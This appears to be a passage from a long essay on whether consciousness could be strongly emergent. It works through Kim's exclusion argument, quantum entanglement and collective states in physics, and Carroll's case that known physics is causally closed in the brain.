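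Yudkowsky's complaint is much harder to answer when the emergence is supposed to be strong, because then the claim is that no explanation exists. Samuel Alexander held that we should accept emergent qualities with "natural piety". In *Emergence*, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim (2006) makes a criticism similar to Yudkowsky's in more technical terms. Emergentists say that a property depends on its base and can't be reduced to it, but this doesn't explain what kind of dependence it is. Irreducibility isn't enough for emergence, since number theory can't be reduced to fluid dynamics either, and nobody thinks number theory emerges from fluid dynamics.

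### What a rolling wheel does to its atoms

One way to give strong emergence more content is to say what emergent properties do. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry argued that conscious experience directs the traffic of nerve impulses, and his favourite comparison was a wheel rolling downhill, which carries its atoms along whether they "like it or not". In a plain sense he was right about the wheel. An atom on the rim of a wheel with radius r follows the curve

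x = r(θ − sin θ), y = r(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle through which the wheel has turned. If a bicycle is moving at 5 metres per second, the atom is momentarily at rest when it touches the road and moving at 10 metres per second at the top. The wheel's size and rotation settle all of this without any information about the atom's neighbours. Had the wheel been square, the atom would have moved differently.

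This is a constraint, a large-scale condition that limits how the parts can move. It isn't an additional force. To stay on its circle around the axle, the atom needs an acceleration towards the centre of v²/r, about seven times that of free fall for a wheel of ordinary size. The forces from neighbouring atoms provide nearly all of it, as the bonds between them stretch slightly. We can check this by spinning a wheel until it breaks. A thin ring bursts when the speed of its rim reaches roughly

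v = √(σ/ρ)

where σ is the strength of the material and ρ its density. For ordinary steel this is about 250 metres per second, whatever the size of the ring. The limit depends on how strongly the atoms hold on to one another and how much mass they have to hold. If roundness itself held them in place, there would be no reason for the ring to fail when the bonds do.

So the wheel's shape "acts on" its atoms only in the sense that we can predict their paths from the shape. A computer that tracked every atom and every force between them would predict the same paths without using the concept of a wheel. If Sperry wanted consciousness to add anything to what the neurons were already doing, he needed a stronger claim, that a prediction from the brain's particles alone would be wrong.

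Kim's *Making Sense of Emergence* (1999) adds that a whole cannot cause its parts to behave in a certain way at the same instant that their behavior gives rise to it. An eddy in a stream, for example, exists at a given instant because each water molecule is moving in a certain way. It makes no sense to say that the eddy also causes that motion at that instant, since without the motion there would be no eddy. But Kim sees nothing circular in saying that the eddy affects where the molecules are a second later, just as a bird's flight at one moment explains where its tail is at the next. If minds act on brains, then, they must do so over time.

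### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim's best-known argument is that an emergent mind has nothing left to cause, even in this delayed way. Philosophers once worried about how an immaterial soul could move a body, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* notes that most of them no longer believe in souls and worry about mental properties instead. Kim's argument applies to these properties, so it is a problem even for someone who thinks the skull contains only brain tissue.

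Imagine a woman at an auction who decides to bid and raises her arm. At the moment of her decision, her brain is in a certain state, N. Signals travel from it down her spinal cord, the muscles of her shoulder contract, and up goes her arm. Four claims about this seem reasonable:

1. Her decision caused her arm to rise.
2. Her decision is distinct from N and from every other physical event.
3. Her arm's rising had a sufficient physical cause, namely N together with the state of the rest of her body.
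4. Actions like this don't always have two separate sufficient causes.

They can't all be true. If N and the rest of her body were enough to raise the arm, and the decision was something else, then either the decision did nothing or the arm's movement had two complete causes. Some events do have two complete causes, as when two gunmen fire fatal shots at the same moment. But it would be very odd if every voluntary movement were like this, and it would not help an emergentist, who wanted the mind to contribute something that the neurons did not.

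Kim argues that the decision exists at the same time as N and because of it, so N doesn't produce the decision the way a spark produces a fire. He therefore rejects a chain in which N causes the decision and the decision causes the arm to rise. He also points out that an unbroken physical chain already runs from N to the muscles.

Saying that minds affect only other mental states doesn't help either. Suppose the decision causes nervousness. The nervousness depends on a later brain state, and whenever that brain state occurs, the nervousness occurs too, whatever came before. So the decision can cause the nervousness only by causing the brain state. Kim points out that we take this for granted when we treat pain. Ibuprofen relieves pain by changing the bodily condition that the pain depends on.

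### Four ways out

**One option is to deny that the decision is distinct from the brain state.** If the decision just is N, there is only one cause. Kim prefers to show this by functional reduction. First we define a decision to raise an arm by its role, perhaps as a state that results from weighing reasons and normally makes the arm rise. Then neuroscientists find which state plays that role in people. If it is N, then N is the decision, so the decision has all of N's effects.

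Most scientists would expect the auction to work this way, but anyone who accepts this account has given up the idea that decisions are strongly emergent. The account also has difficulty explaining sensations. We could define pain as a state that results from injury and leads to withdrawal, but many philosophers, including Kim, think this leaves out the fact that pain hurts. A philosopher can still insist that the hurting is identical to a brain state, but nobody can derive that identity. It is also hard to identify pain with one kind of brain state because an octopus's nervous system is built very differently from ours, unless octopus pain and human pain are different properties with the same name.

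**Epiphenomenalism** denies that mental states cause anything. Alexander mocked it as the belief in a kind of nobility that lives off the work of its inferiors and exists only for show. It is consistent with everything physicists have measured, but its consequences are hard to believe. When someone burns a hand and says "that hurts", the pain does not help cause the words. Philosophers would have written the same books about the mystery of experience if nobody had ever had an experience. An epiphenomenalist can reply that our reports are still reliable, because the same brain states produce both the pain and the words. But then it is a matter of luck that the psychophysical laws produce feelings that match what we say about them.

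One option is to **deny closure**, as Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong did in 2005. In their account, earlier physical events in a sufficiently complex system cause an emergent state, which then has basic causal powers of its own and helps the physical state produce what comes next. The woman's neurons alone, under the ordinary laws of physics, would then not be enough to raise her arm.

This reply exposes a weak point in Kim's reasoning. He argues that if N guarantees the decision, and the decision guarantees the arm's rising, then N guarantees the arm's rising and can count as its cause. But an emergentist can agree that N guarantees the movement and say that it does so only because the decision contributes. To rule this out, Kim needs the further claim that physical laws alone take the brain from N to the movement, which O'Connor and Wong reject. That disagreement depends on whether the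 particles in brains behave as physics predicts, so no argument about the meaning of "cause" can settle it. A defender of O'Connor and Wong should be able to say where the particles don't behave that way. The physical evidence so far strongly favours closure.

One reply to the exclusion argument is to allow both the neurons and the mind as causes. The philosopher Ned Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, thinks Kim wrongly treats causation as a fixed amount of work, so that if the neurons do all of it, none remains for the mind. If there are causal laws at several levels, the laws at each level can identify a sufficient cause, and adding the causes' contributions together makes no sense.

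Christian List and Peter Menzies developed a more precise version of this reply in 2009, building on work by James Woodward and others. Woodward's interventionist theory says roughly that X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. For List and Menzies, a cause has to make a difference, which takes two conditions:

- If the cause were present, the effect would occur.
- If the cause were absent, the effect would not occur.

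Let N be the exact pattern of activity across millions of neurons in the woman's brain. If a few neurons had fired a millisecond later, the pattern would not have been N, but she would still have decided to bid and her arm would still have gone up. So N fails the second condition, while her decision meets it, because without the decision her arm would have stayed down. By this standard, her decision caused her arm to go up and the exact neural pattern did not, which is nearly the reverse of Kim's conclusion.

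This is a good account of why we explain bids by decisions, and it resembles Hoel's case for higher-level causes. But List and Menzies don't need the decision to have any power that neurons lack. If we group together all the neural patterns that amount to deciding to bid, then "her brain was in one of these patterns" makes exactly the same difference as "she decided to bid". The test also can't show that an experience does anything beyond what its neural base does. Suppose pain had no effects but a strict law tied it to certain brain states. As long as that law held, removing the pain would require changing the brain state, and then the hand would stay on the hot pan, so the test would wrongly count the pain as a cause.

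### Would glaciers lose their powers too?

If Kim's reasoning is sound, it seems to apply to more than minds. A glacier carves grooves in rock, but its molecules seem sufficient to carve them. A heart pumps blood, but so do its cells. We could repeat the argument at each level until only the particles of fundamental physics caused anything. Block adds that physicists don't know for certain that there is a bottom level. If matter had smaller and smaller parts without end, smaller causes would exclude every larger one, and nothing would ever cause anything. He imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that we can't know whether cancer has ever killed anyone until physicists settle whether there is a bottom level. We would rightly reject that argument, so Block concludes that the idea of exclusion between levels must be mistaken.

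Kim answers that glaciers and hearts have what he calls micro-based properties, which consist in having certain parts, with certain properties, in a certain arrangement. His simplest example is a vase with a mass of one kilogram. No molecule in the vase has that mass, so when the vase falls it does things that no single molecule could do. But having a mass of one kilogram is just having parts whose masses add up to one kilogram. The vase doesn't compete with its arranged molecules as a cause, because it is those molecules in that arrangement. *Kim's toppling house of cards* describes an objection by the philosopher Paul Noordhof, who thinks the powers still drain away to the parts and their arrangement. But if the vase and its arranged molecules are identical, they have the same powers, so none can drain from one to the other.

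Block's better objection is that many properties occur in several arrangements of parts, so they can't be identical to any one of them. Diamond and glass are both rigid, although only diamond is a crystal, and rigid bodies made of either obey the same laws of rotation. Temperature also takes different forms in a gas and a solid. Kim tends to split such properties up, so diamond would have one kind of rigidity and glass another. That seems a serious drawback, since the same laws cover both.

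But Kim doesn't need to split them up to keep the glacier as a cause. Each glacier is some arrangement of ice and rock fragments, even if no two glaciers are alike, and that identity is enough to keep it from competing with its parts. A geologist who says that the glacier cut the grooves isn't adding anything to the forces between the ice, the stones frozen into it and the bedrock. The same holds for a decision, if something is a decision because of the role it plays. But an experience that no arrangement of particles could entail, such as Chalmers believes in, would be something extra, and it would have to change the motion of particles in the brain or have no effect on them.

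## Whether entanglement and measurement show new laws at larger scales

Strong emergence of the mind would be easier to accept if strong emergence already occurred elsewhere in physics. Several philosophers and physicists think it occurs in quantum mechanics. Their examples are systems such as pairs of entangled electrons, superconductors and light detectors, and don't involve minds.

### Two pairs with identical members

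Every electron has spin, a built-in magnetism that gives one of two results, "up" or "down", along whatever axis an experimenter chooses. Write ↑ and ↓ for the results along the vertical z axis, with electron 1 listed first. Two of the entangled states open to a pair are

singlet = (↑↓ − ↓↑)/√2

triplet = (↑↓ + ↓↑)/√2

In both the singlet state and the triplet state with zero total spin along z, measuring the two electrons along z always gives opposite results. Measuring either electron alone gives up half the time and down half the time along any axis, whichever state the pair is in. So each electron's separate description is the same in both states.

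Now measure along the horizontal x axis, with → and ← for the two results. In terms of these,

↑ = (→ + ←)/√2 and ↓ = (→ − ←)/√2

Substituting and multiplying out gives

singlet = (←→ − →←)/√2

triplet = (→→ − ←←)/√2

When both spins are measured along x, the electrons in the singlet always give opposite results, and those in the triplet always give the same result. Complete descriptions of each electron separately therefore leave out information about the pair that determines whether the results always match or never do.

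### Fusion, and what the equation already covers

In *How Properties Emerge* (1997), the philosopher Paul Humphreys proposed a theory of emergence that fits entangled states. In what he calls fusion, a property of one thing and a property of another combine into a single property of the pair, and the two originals stop existing. As Manafu explains in *The Prospects for Fusion Emergence* (2015), this is meant to defeat Kim's exclusion argument, because properties that no longer exist can't compete with the new one as causes. Humphreys later called entangled states the clearest case. In 1999, Michael Silberstein and John McGeever also made entanglement their main example of real rather than merely apparent emergence.

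An entangled system as a whole has a state that its parts don't determine, but that doesn't give it a law of its own. Humphreys's list of the marks of emergence, quoted on the website Science 2.0, includes "holism" and "law difference" separately, and entanglement has only the first.

Suppose an experimenter applies a magnetic field along z to electron 1 of a triplet pair and leaves electron 2 alone. Experiments on single electrons show that the spin turns about the field 28 billion times a second per tesla. Half a turn reverses the sign of ↑ relative to ↓, which changes the plus in the triplet to a minus and makes it a singlet. In a field of a thousandth of a tesla, this takes about 18 nanoseconds. Physicists can therefore use the usual Schrödinger equation and a rate measured on single electrons to predict when a pair that always agreed along x will always disagree.

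The equation also predicts how entanglement arises. Two electrons can start with separate states, ↑ and ↓, and become entangled through their ordinary interaction. A physicist who had never observed an entangled pair could therefore calculate all of its correlations in advance, which Broad thought was impossible for the properties of silver chloride.

Some of the dispute is about what "parts" means. If the parts are the electrons' present separate states, the x-axis result doesn't follow from them, and entanglement technically meets the definition of strong emergence. If the parts also include how the electrons were prepared and how they interact, the result does follow. Only the first reading supports Humphreys, and it adds no new laws of physics.

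Fusion is hard to apply to minds in any case. Wong objected that mental states occur alongside neural activity, whereas fusion would make that activity vanish. Humphreys answered that only some of a system's properties fuse and the rest keep it working, much as entangled electrons keep their mass and charge. Manafu replied that the properties that fuse may be ones the system needs, and that no physics textbook defines a fusion operation.

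He also doubts Humphreys's chemical example, the covalent bond, in which atoms share electrons. Humphreys contrasts it with the ionic bond, in which charged atoms attract each other but nothing fuses. But bonds form a continuum. No bond is purely ionic, and chemistry textbooks draw the line between the two kinds in slightly different places. It would be odd if a new kind of whole began at a cut-off chosen for convenience. Tiehen and Kronz, who developed Humphreys's idea in *Emergence and Quantum Mechanics* (2002), judged its limitations "substantial".

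### Collective states that don't depend on detail

In 2000, Robert Laughlin and David Pines argued that some collective states of very large numbers of particles follow their own organising principles, to which the theory of the particles is irrelevant. Laughlin had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the fractional quantum Hall effect.

A superconducting ring is a good example. A current can circulate in it indefinitely and trap magnetic flux, which is field strength times area. The flux comes only in whole multiples of one tiny amount, which is the same for lead or tin, for clean metal or dirty, and for a ring of any shape. The reason is that the electrons move in pairs that share one wave function. Going once round the ring shifts the phase of this wave function by 2eΦ/ħ, where Φ is the flux and e the size of the electron's charge. The wave function must return to its starting value,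 so the shift has to be a whole number n of full turns:

2eΦ/ħ = 2πn, and therefore Φ = nh/2e

Laughlin (2000), in *Mesoscopic Protection*, objects to the common belief that such exact results follow deductively from microscopic physics, and calls them "protected" by large-scale organisation. Nobody could learn the spacing of a metal's atoms from its trapped flux, but the argument above uses ordinary quantum mechanics throughout, and the answer still depends on one microscopic fact, whether the electrons go round singly or in pairs. Fritz London had predicted steps of h/e. Experiments in 1961 found steps half that size, which was good evidence for pairs.

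The fractional quantum Hall effect occurs in a thin sheet of electrons close to absolute zero in a strong magnetic field. Disturbances in the sheet can carry a third of an electron's charge, although no electron has split. Lancaster and Pexton trace this to long-range correlations among the electrons and call the resulting properties "strongly irreducible". Laughlin explained the effect in 1983 by guessing the electrons' joint wave function. Computer solutions of the Schrödinger equation for small numbers of electrons overlapped with his guess by more than 99 per cent. The equation that governs one electron therefore also governs this effect, at least in the cases that can be solved.

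That qualification is the best part of Laughlin and Pines's case. A general state of 300 spins needs 2³⁰⁰ amplitudes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody will ever derive superconductivity by listing amplitudes, so physicists need new concepts, as Anderson said. Laughlin and Pines correctly predict that certain measurements will come out the same whatever the microscopic details, but they don't predict that any electron will depart from the Schrödinger equation.

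*The Middle Way*, a 2000 paper by Laughlin, Pines and three colleagues, raises the possibility of undiscovered organising principles at scales between atoms and everyday objects, including in living matter. This is a reason to do experiments at those scales, but it isn't yet a testable law. Laughlin goes further in *A Different Universe* and says that physical law follows from collective behaviour instead of the other way round. On that view, even the laws of the known particles might be collective effects, like sound in a crystal. Those laws would then be expected to fail at extremely short distances, and the failure would be no more likely to be seen in a brain than in any other matter.

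### Does a warm detector have a wave function?

In *Contextual Wavefunction Collapse* (2018), Barbara Drossel and George Ellis propose a limit to quantum theory. They follow a single photon into a photodiode, a light detector made from a semiconductor crystal. The photon puts an electron into a superposition of two states, bound in place and free to move. If the electron is free, an electric field pulls it away and it knocks other electrons loose, starting an avalanche that produces a current large enough to read.

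The crucial step comes before the avalanche. The crystal is warm, so its atoms vibrate, and the vibrations act on the free electron. According to decoherence theory, this hides the interference between "bound" and "free" but leaves both alternatives in the joint state of electron and crystal. Drossel and Ellis accept the calculation for the electron but deny that the crystal's vibrations have one overall wave function. They call the vibrations a heat bath, and they think the Schrödinger equation holds inside it only for about the thermal time

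t = ħ/kT

where T is the temperature and k the same constant as in the gas law. At room temperature t is about 25 femtoseconds, or millionths of a billionth of a second. There is a matching length, about 4 nanometres for a free electron. Beyond these scales the bath changes at random, so it can't hold the other half of an entangled state, and the electron ends up either bound or free. Consciousness has no part in this, except that people decide which detectors to build.

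In their account, "context" means both the structure of the crystal and the heat bath. The crystal's structure determines which energies an electron can have, and hence what the detector can detect. Physicists can calculate this from the atoms, so it is no more mysterious than a wheel guiding the atoms in its rim. Ellis often describes top-down causation this way, and Closer to Truth's *Ellis’s Strong Emergence and Top-Down Causation* quotes him as saying that it doesn't violate physical laws. The heat bath is different because the basic equation is supposed to stop working there.

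Their main argument is that physicists should not assume that the wave function of 10²³ particles exists, because nobody can prepare or measure it. This is a fair complaint about evidence but a poor reason to conclude that the Schrödinger equation fails. Nobody can list the position of every molecule in a litre of air either, and no physicist infers from this that the molecules violate the laws of motion.

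Drossel and Ellis also need to explain what the bath does instead. They add no new term to the Schrödinger equation. They grant that a full theory, including the electron's effect on the bath, has yet to be worked out, and in 2018 they were still discussing possible experiments. One would look for small departures from the standard formula for the rate at which light frees electrons, which might reveal how soon collapse begins. A more direct test, possible in principle, would be to reverse every interaction between the electron and the crystal. The interference would return if quantum theory is universal, but not if Drossel and Ellis are right. Experimenters have done something similar with cold crystals, in which billions of ions jointly absorb one photon and release it on demand. Drossel and Ellis reply that these crystals work only because the experimenters keep them cold and isolated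 from any heat bath.

### Interference with larger and larger objects

Experiments with heavy particles constrain any theory in which size alone ends quantum behaviour. In *Matter-wave interference with particles selected from a molecular library*, Eibenberger, Gerlich and colleagues (2013) found interference in molecules of 810 atoms, with masses above 10,000 atomic mass units (a hydrogen atom is about one unit). The same group passed 25,000 units in 2019. Pedalino and colleagues hold the current mass record for an interference experiment, with sodium clumps of more than 170,000 units, heavier than a typical antibody.

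The Vienna group rates such tests by "macroscopicity", which measures how strictly an experiment rules out a general class of changes to the Schrödinger equation. In these changes, superpositions break down at random, and the rate rises roughly as the square of the mass. A sodium clump has the mass of about 310 million electrons and spends about 0.012 seconds between the first and last gratings, so a test of equal strength with a single electron would have to last roughly

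0.012 s × (3.1 × 10⁸)² ≈ 10¹⁵ s

The full analysis gives 10¹⁵·⁵ seconds, or 100 million years, and the macroscopicity is the exponent, 15.5. The University of Vienna quotes Sebastian Pedalino as saying that quantum mechanics needs no alternative models at this scale, but the result is far from ruling out some of them. At the rate set by the best-known objective-collapse theory, the roughly 170,000 protons and neutrons in a clump would together undergo one collapse in nearly 2,000 years.

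The same apparatus produced much stronger bands with clumps of 400,000 to a million units, with a contrast of 66 per cent compared with about 10 per cent for the lighter clumps. At those masses and speeds, classical trajectories would produce the same bands, so the result doesn't count as a record. Pedalino and colleagues calculate that the quantum and classical predictions would differ again if the clumps were slowed from 160 to about 25 metres per second.

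Mass is only one measure of how large a quantum superposition is. Another experiment put a vibrating crystal with an effective mass of 16 micrograms, some 60 trillion times that of a sodium clump, into a superposition of two motions. But the displacement was only about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, less than a thousandth of the width of a proton. Yadin and Fadel (2026), in *Macroscopic quantum coherence and entanglement in mechanical systems*, therefore use two measures. The first is how far a superposition extends in position or momentum, in atomic units. The second is how many atoms must be entangled to account for the data. For recent experiments on mechanical vibrations, they find evidence of between 100,000 and 10 million entangled atoms.

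None of this refutes Drossel and Ellis, whose limit depends on heat and contact rather than mass, because the sodium clumps fly through a very good vacuum and the crystal vibrations are extremely cold. *Physicists Quantum-Entangled a Levitating Speck of Glass With Light at Room Temperature* (Starr, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to testing their limit, in which the motion of a glass bead held up by a laser beam became entangled with light. Anyone who thinks that warm objects can't be entangled has to explain this result. Drossel and Ellis can still say that the bead's overall motion was well isolated from the jiggling of its atoms, and that only the jiggling lacks a wave function. But the more they restrict their proposal to the inside of the heat bath, the harder it is to distinguish from ordinary decoherence.

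### Strong emergence with no limit on quantum theory

In *Quantum Processes Under Epistemic Constraints*, a doctoral dissertation at the University at Albany, Varun Premkumar Immanuel (2026) accepts strong emergence but holds that quantum theory applies to systems of any size or mass. He considers "epistemic constraints" strongly emergent. These are the definite conditions of an experiment that people can state in ordinary language and agree on, such as "the detector clicked". He classes phonons and other collective behaviour in materials as weakly emergent. He does not think that something new appears above a certain number of atoms, or that an observer has to be conscious, since a robot with language could also be an observer.

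His argument starts from the fact that nobody can give an atom a quantum state without saying how some apparatus prepared or measured it. By contrast, we can describe two ants without mentioning their colony. He argues that we already need the large-scale whole to specify the quantum parts, so the whole can't be derived from the parts alone.

The obvious objection is that this confuses how we find out about atoms with what atoms depend on. Saturn's rings, for example, don't depend on the telescopes astronomers needed to discover them. Premkumar Immanuel anticipates the comparison and answers that, for atoms, the limit holds in principle and not just in practice. To account for the early universe, when there was no apparatus, he says we need only imagine an observer, just as we imagine a clock when we say how long something lasted before clocks existed. But if an imaginary observer is enough,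 it is hard to see what role the emergent feature played at the time.

His view includes a rule that a quantum system near a body with definite properties has some probability, in any given interval, of undergoing a measurement instead of continuing to follow the Schrödinger equation. If that probability is a fact about nature, it should have a value that experimenters can look for, and his view becomes a kind of collapse theory, which is hard to reconcile with leaving quantum theory unchanged. If the probability only helps physicists decide whether to apply the Schrödinger equation or the measurement rule, it doesn't change how the particles behave.

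## Whether known physics leaves room for consciousness to act

If experience has powers of its own, some particles in the brain must move in ways that the equations for superconductors and entangled pairs don't predict. Causal closure rules this out. It is the thesis that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause, and Kim's exclusion argument relies on it. Sean Carroll makes a detailed physical case for closure in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* and in a more technical companion, *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). "Supervenes" means that nothing in the everyday world could differ unless something in the underlying fields differed too.

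### Carroll's argument

Carroll's starting point is the Core Theory, a name he takes from the physicist Frank Wilczek. It combines the standard model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity, restricted to places where gravity is weak. Its ingredients are fields, which have values everywhere in space, and a particle is a small packet of energy in one of them. The theory doesn't cover dark matter, the Big Bang or the neighbourhood of a black hole. The argument runs roughly as follows:

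1. A brain consists of electrons, protons and neutrons, which exchange less than 100 electronvolts when they interact there.
2. Experiments have confirmed the Core Theory at energies up to about 100 billion electronvolts.
3. Unknown physics at still higher energies can affect the brain only through a few quantities, such as the electron's mass and charge, which physicists have already measured.
4. Any unknown particle or force at lower energies is too weak to affect a neuron, or experimenters would have found it.
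5. A particle responds only to the fields at its own location, so an electron obeys the same law in a brain as in a rock.
6. The Core Theory therefore determines what the particles in a brain do, apart from the randomness of quantum measurement.

An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a difference of one volt. An ion that crosses the membrane of a resting neuron gains or loses about 0.07 electronvolts, and breaking a bond in a water molecule takes about 5. The tests therefore reach energies a billion times higher than any in biology.

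The third step comes from effective field theory, the method physicists use to describe low energies without knowing the physics at high ones. An undiscovered particle whose mass is equivalent to an energy M typically changes a process at energy E by a fraction of about (E/M)². For a chemical reaction at 10 electronvolts and a particle just above 100 billion electronvolts, that is about one part in 10²⁰. Larger effects are possible, but they only shift quantities such as the electron's charge, and the measured charge already includes the shift.

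### Why a hidden force should have shown up

Suppose an unknown particle X could push electrons around in the brain. The formula for an electron and an X bouncing off each other also gives the rate at which an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, annihilate into an X and an anti-X. Because of this relationship, which physicists call crossing symmetry, colliders can make X if it has a noticeable effect on electrons.

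The LEP collider at CERN provided one of the limits Carroll uses. In the early 1990s it produced some 17 million Z bosons, heavy particles that decay almost at once into any lighter pair of particles they interact with. Some of these pairs escape the detectors but still shorten the Z's life. Physicists used that effect to calculate the number of kinds of light neutrino as 2.9840 ± 0.0082, later corrected to 2.9963 ± 0.0074. Three kinds are known, and one more light particle that interacted with the Z as a neutrino does would have raised the result to about four. Even such a particle would be useless for moving matter in neurons, since about 60 billion neutrinos from the Sun pass through every square centimetre of your head each second with almost no effect.

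The Z measurement doesn't cover particles that don't interact with the Z, and a very light particle with feeble interactions could produce a long-range "fifth force" that colliders would miss. Experimenters look for such forces with delicate pendulums. In 2020 a group at the University of Washington found that any extra force as strong as gravity must have a range shorter than about 39 micrometres, roughly the width of a large neuron. Gravity is far too weak to matter here, since the electric force on a single ion inside a neuron's membrane is about three trillion times the gravitational pull between two whole cell bodies 50 micrometres apart.

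Pendulums are less sensitive to forces at shorter distances, but molecules can be used to test for them. In 2013 Edcel Salumbides and colleagues compared the measured and calculated frequencies of light absorbed by hydrogen molecules. They found that any extra force between two nuclei a chemical bond apart could be no more than about a hundred-millionth of their electrical repulsion.

### The same electron in a rock and in a brain

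All of these tests use a few particles at a time or lifeless matter. Carroll concedes that they don't strictly exclude a law that takes effect only in large, complex arrangements. He relies on locality, the fifth step, to argue against such a law. In the Core Theory, what a field does at a point depends only on the fields at that point and how they are changing there. An electron in the visual cortex responds to the electric field where it is. Other neurons can alter that field, but the fact that they form a brain has no separate effect on the electron.

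He contrasts this with bacteria that switch genes on when their colony becomes crowded. A bacterium can do this because it has internal machinery that measures the concentration of a chemical. As far as anyone knows, an electron has no internal parts that could measure anything.

Carroll adds that a brain isn't dense by the standards of particle physics. It contains about 10²⁷ particles, but dividing it into cubes as wide as the electron's Compton wavelength (about 2 × 10⁻¹² metres, a natural length for quantum effects involving electrons) gives fewer than one particle per 100,000 cubes. This is a good answer to anyone who expects physics to break down when particles are crowded together. It is less effective against an emergentist, who thinks the arrangement of the particles matters and would expect nothing unusual in equally dense matter without that arrangement.

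So a defender of extra mental powers has to give up locality in brains, and Carroll asks to see the replacement. He sketches two possible forms. In one, the mass m and charge q of a particle depend on the whole situation S, including its mental aspects:

m → m(S), q → q(S)

In the other, the mind alters the odds of quantum results. Instead of the square of the amplitude ψ, the probability of result a becomes some function that also depends on a mental quantity M:

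p(a) = |ψₐ|² → p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ)

Neither is a theory yet, because nobody has said what S or M is, how it changes, or what the function looks like.

Giving each particle its own mental state creates a different problem. Carroll points out that the rate at which electrons scatter depends on how many states an electron can be in, and the measured rates fit two, spin up and spin down. Chemistry also fits two states, since an atomic orbital holds two electrons, one for each spin. If electrons could also be happy or sad, each orbital would hold four, and beryllium, with four electrons, would be as inert as helium.

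Anyone who thinks consciousness is something more than the particles must therefore either write down how the equations change in brains or accept that consciousness changes no physical behaviour, including everything people say about it.

### Does conservation of energy settle the matter?

An older and simpler objection is that a non-physical mind can't move anything without creating energy. The physicist Avshalom Elitzur accepts this objection, although he concludes that consciousness does act on the physical world. In *Consciousness makes a difference* (2009) he argues that if anything other than mechanical forces affected a billiard ball, energy and momentum would not be conserved, and that the same must hold for a person picking a rose.

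Energy is conserved only in a system that nothing outside acts on. Someone who thinks an immaterial mind acts on the brain denies that the brain's matter is such a system, so the objection from energy conservation assumes what it is meant to prove. A new influence can also leave total energy conserved if the term it adds to the equations stays the same over time, though some of the energy then belongs to that term. A mind that only affected which of two quantum outcomes of equal energy occurred wouldn't need to supply any energy.

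Direct measurements of the body's energy are also too imprecise to rule out an unknown influence on neurons. In the 1890s Wilbur Atwater and Edward Rosa sealed volunteers in a calorimeter and found that the energy they gave off matched the energy from their food to within about 1 per cent. A resting person gives off about 100 watts, so a discrepancy of 1 watt could go undetected. Opening one of the voltage-controlled channels that let ions into a neuron takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. With 1 watt, an unknown influence could open more than 100 million channels per neuron every second.

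Conservation of energy is more useful for questioning particular proposals. If a thought changes the charge of the electrons in a brain, it also changes their energy, and Carroll asks whether some "mental sector" makes up the difference. Proponents should be able to answer that, but the law alone doesn't rule out an answer.

### How much do we know about physics inside conscious beings?

In *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020), Don Page, a physicist at the University of Alberta, remarks that there is "virtually no direct evidence" on whether the Core Theory fully describes the physics of conscious beings. Physicists do their precise experiments on inanimate matter because it is easier. If new physics occurs only where there is experience, experiments with colliders and pendulums would have missed it.

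Page also proposes a specific way locality could fail. He thinks an experience contains far more information than the handful of fields at any one point could supply, so the mathematical quantity that determines it must involve many atoms at once. If that quantity also affects how the atoms evolve, a signal might cross the region responsible for the experience faster than light. The signal would arrive at most 10⁻¹⁷ seconds early if the region were 3 nanometres wide, the smallest width he thinks plausible, and up to 300 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) early if it were 10 centimetres wide. He suggests sending X-rays into one side of such a region and checking whether any come out of the other side too soon, though his guesses for the energy of the effect range from 10⁻²⁰ to 1,000 electronvolts.

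Page considers it most plausible that there is no effect. His only objection to Carroll is that the fifth step extends a rule from rocks to brains without a test in brains. That is fair, but "virtually no direct evidence" is a slight overstatement. Hospitals routinely use magnetic resonance to identify chemicals in the brains of people who are awake. The spacing between the signals of different molecules depends on how their electrons shield the nuclei from the magnet, and it matches the spacing in a test tube to within a few hundredths of a part per million. If the charge or mass of electrons throughout that tissue differed by even several per cent, the signals would move. But each spectrum averages over about a cubic centimetre and several minutes, so it would miss a rare or very local effect.

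In *Putting Consciousness First* (2021), his reply to Carroll and other critics, the philosopher Philip Goff questions the evidence on biological grounds. He says we know the brain's chemistry and roughly what its large regions do, but very little about how cells carry out those functions. One pixel of a brain scan covers some 5.5 million neurons. He noted that researchers hadn't finished mapping the connections in a maggot's brain. They have since finished, and in 2024 they published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons.

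Carroll bases his case on particle physics, so it doesn't depend on neuroscience showing that ordinary electrochemistry accounts for everything a brain does. Goff is right that neuroscience can't yet show this, but our ignorance of how neurons produce a decision gives no more support to new forces than our ignorance of how high-temperature superconductors work. Goff's point matters only to someone who already has reason to doubt that the laws governing particles also hold in the brain.

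### Adding to a theory without changing it

Goff also disputes the inference, arguing that consciousness may play a causal role even if the Core Theory is completely correct. His two versions of this reply lead to opposite predictions.

Goff's first version is a form of panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. He proposes that physical properties are themselves forms of consciousness. Physics describes what charge does but not what it is in itself, which Goff suggests is a very simple kind of experience. Doing physics is then like playing chess without knowing what the pieces are made of. On this view, the Core Theory is unchanged, and consciousness causes everything that happens because nothing else exists.

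In a 2021 blog post, *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, Carroll answers by comparing a wooden table and an iron table that hold up identical coffee cups. The iron does hold up its cup, but it doesn't help explain why the cup stays put, since wood does just as well. Likewise, if a world made of experience and a purely physical world behave identically, the experience doesn't explain the behaviour.

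Goff can fairly say that his view is not epiphenomenalism, because the iron really is holding the cup. But his view predicts no observable difference, so it is compatible with all of physics, and no experiment in physics could support it.

Goff's second version is strong emergence of the kind O'Connor and Wong defend, in which a conscious brain adds powers to those of its particles. Goff grants that a superintelligence using only the Core Theory would mispredict where some of the brain's particles end up. But he denies that this changes the Core Theory, which could still be a complete account of what particles can do by themselves. He says we should think of this as a new neurobiological law starting to operate, not as particle physics breaking down.

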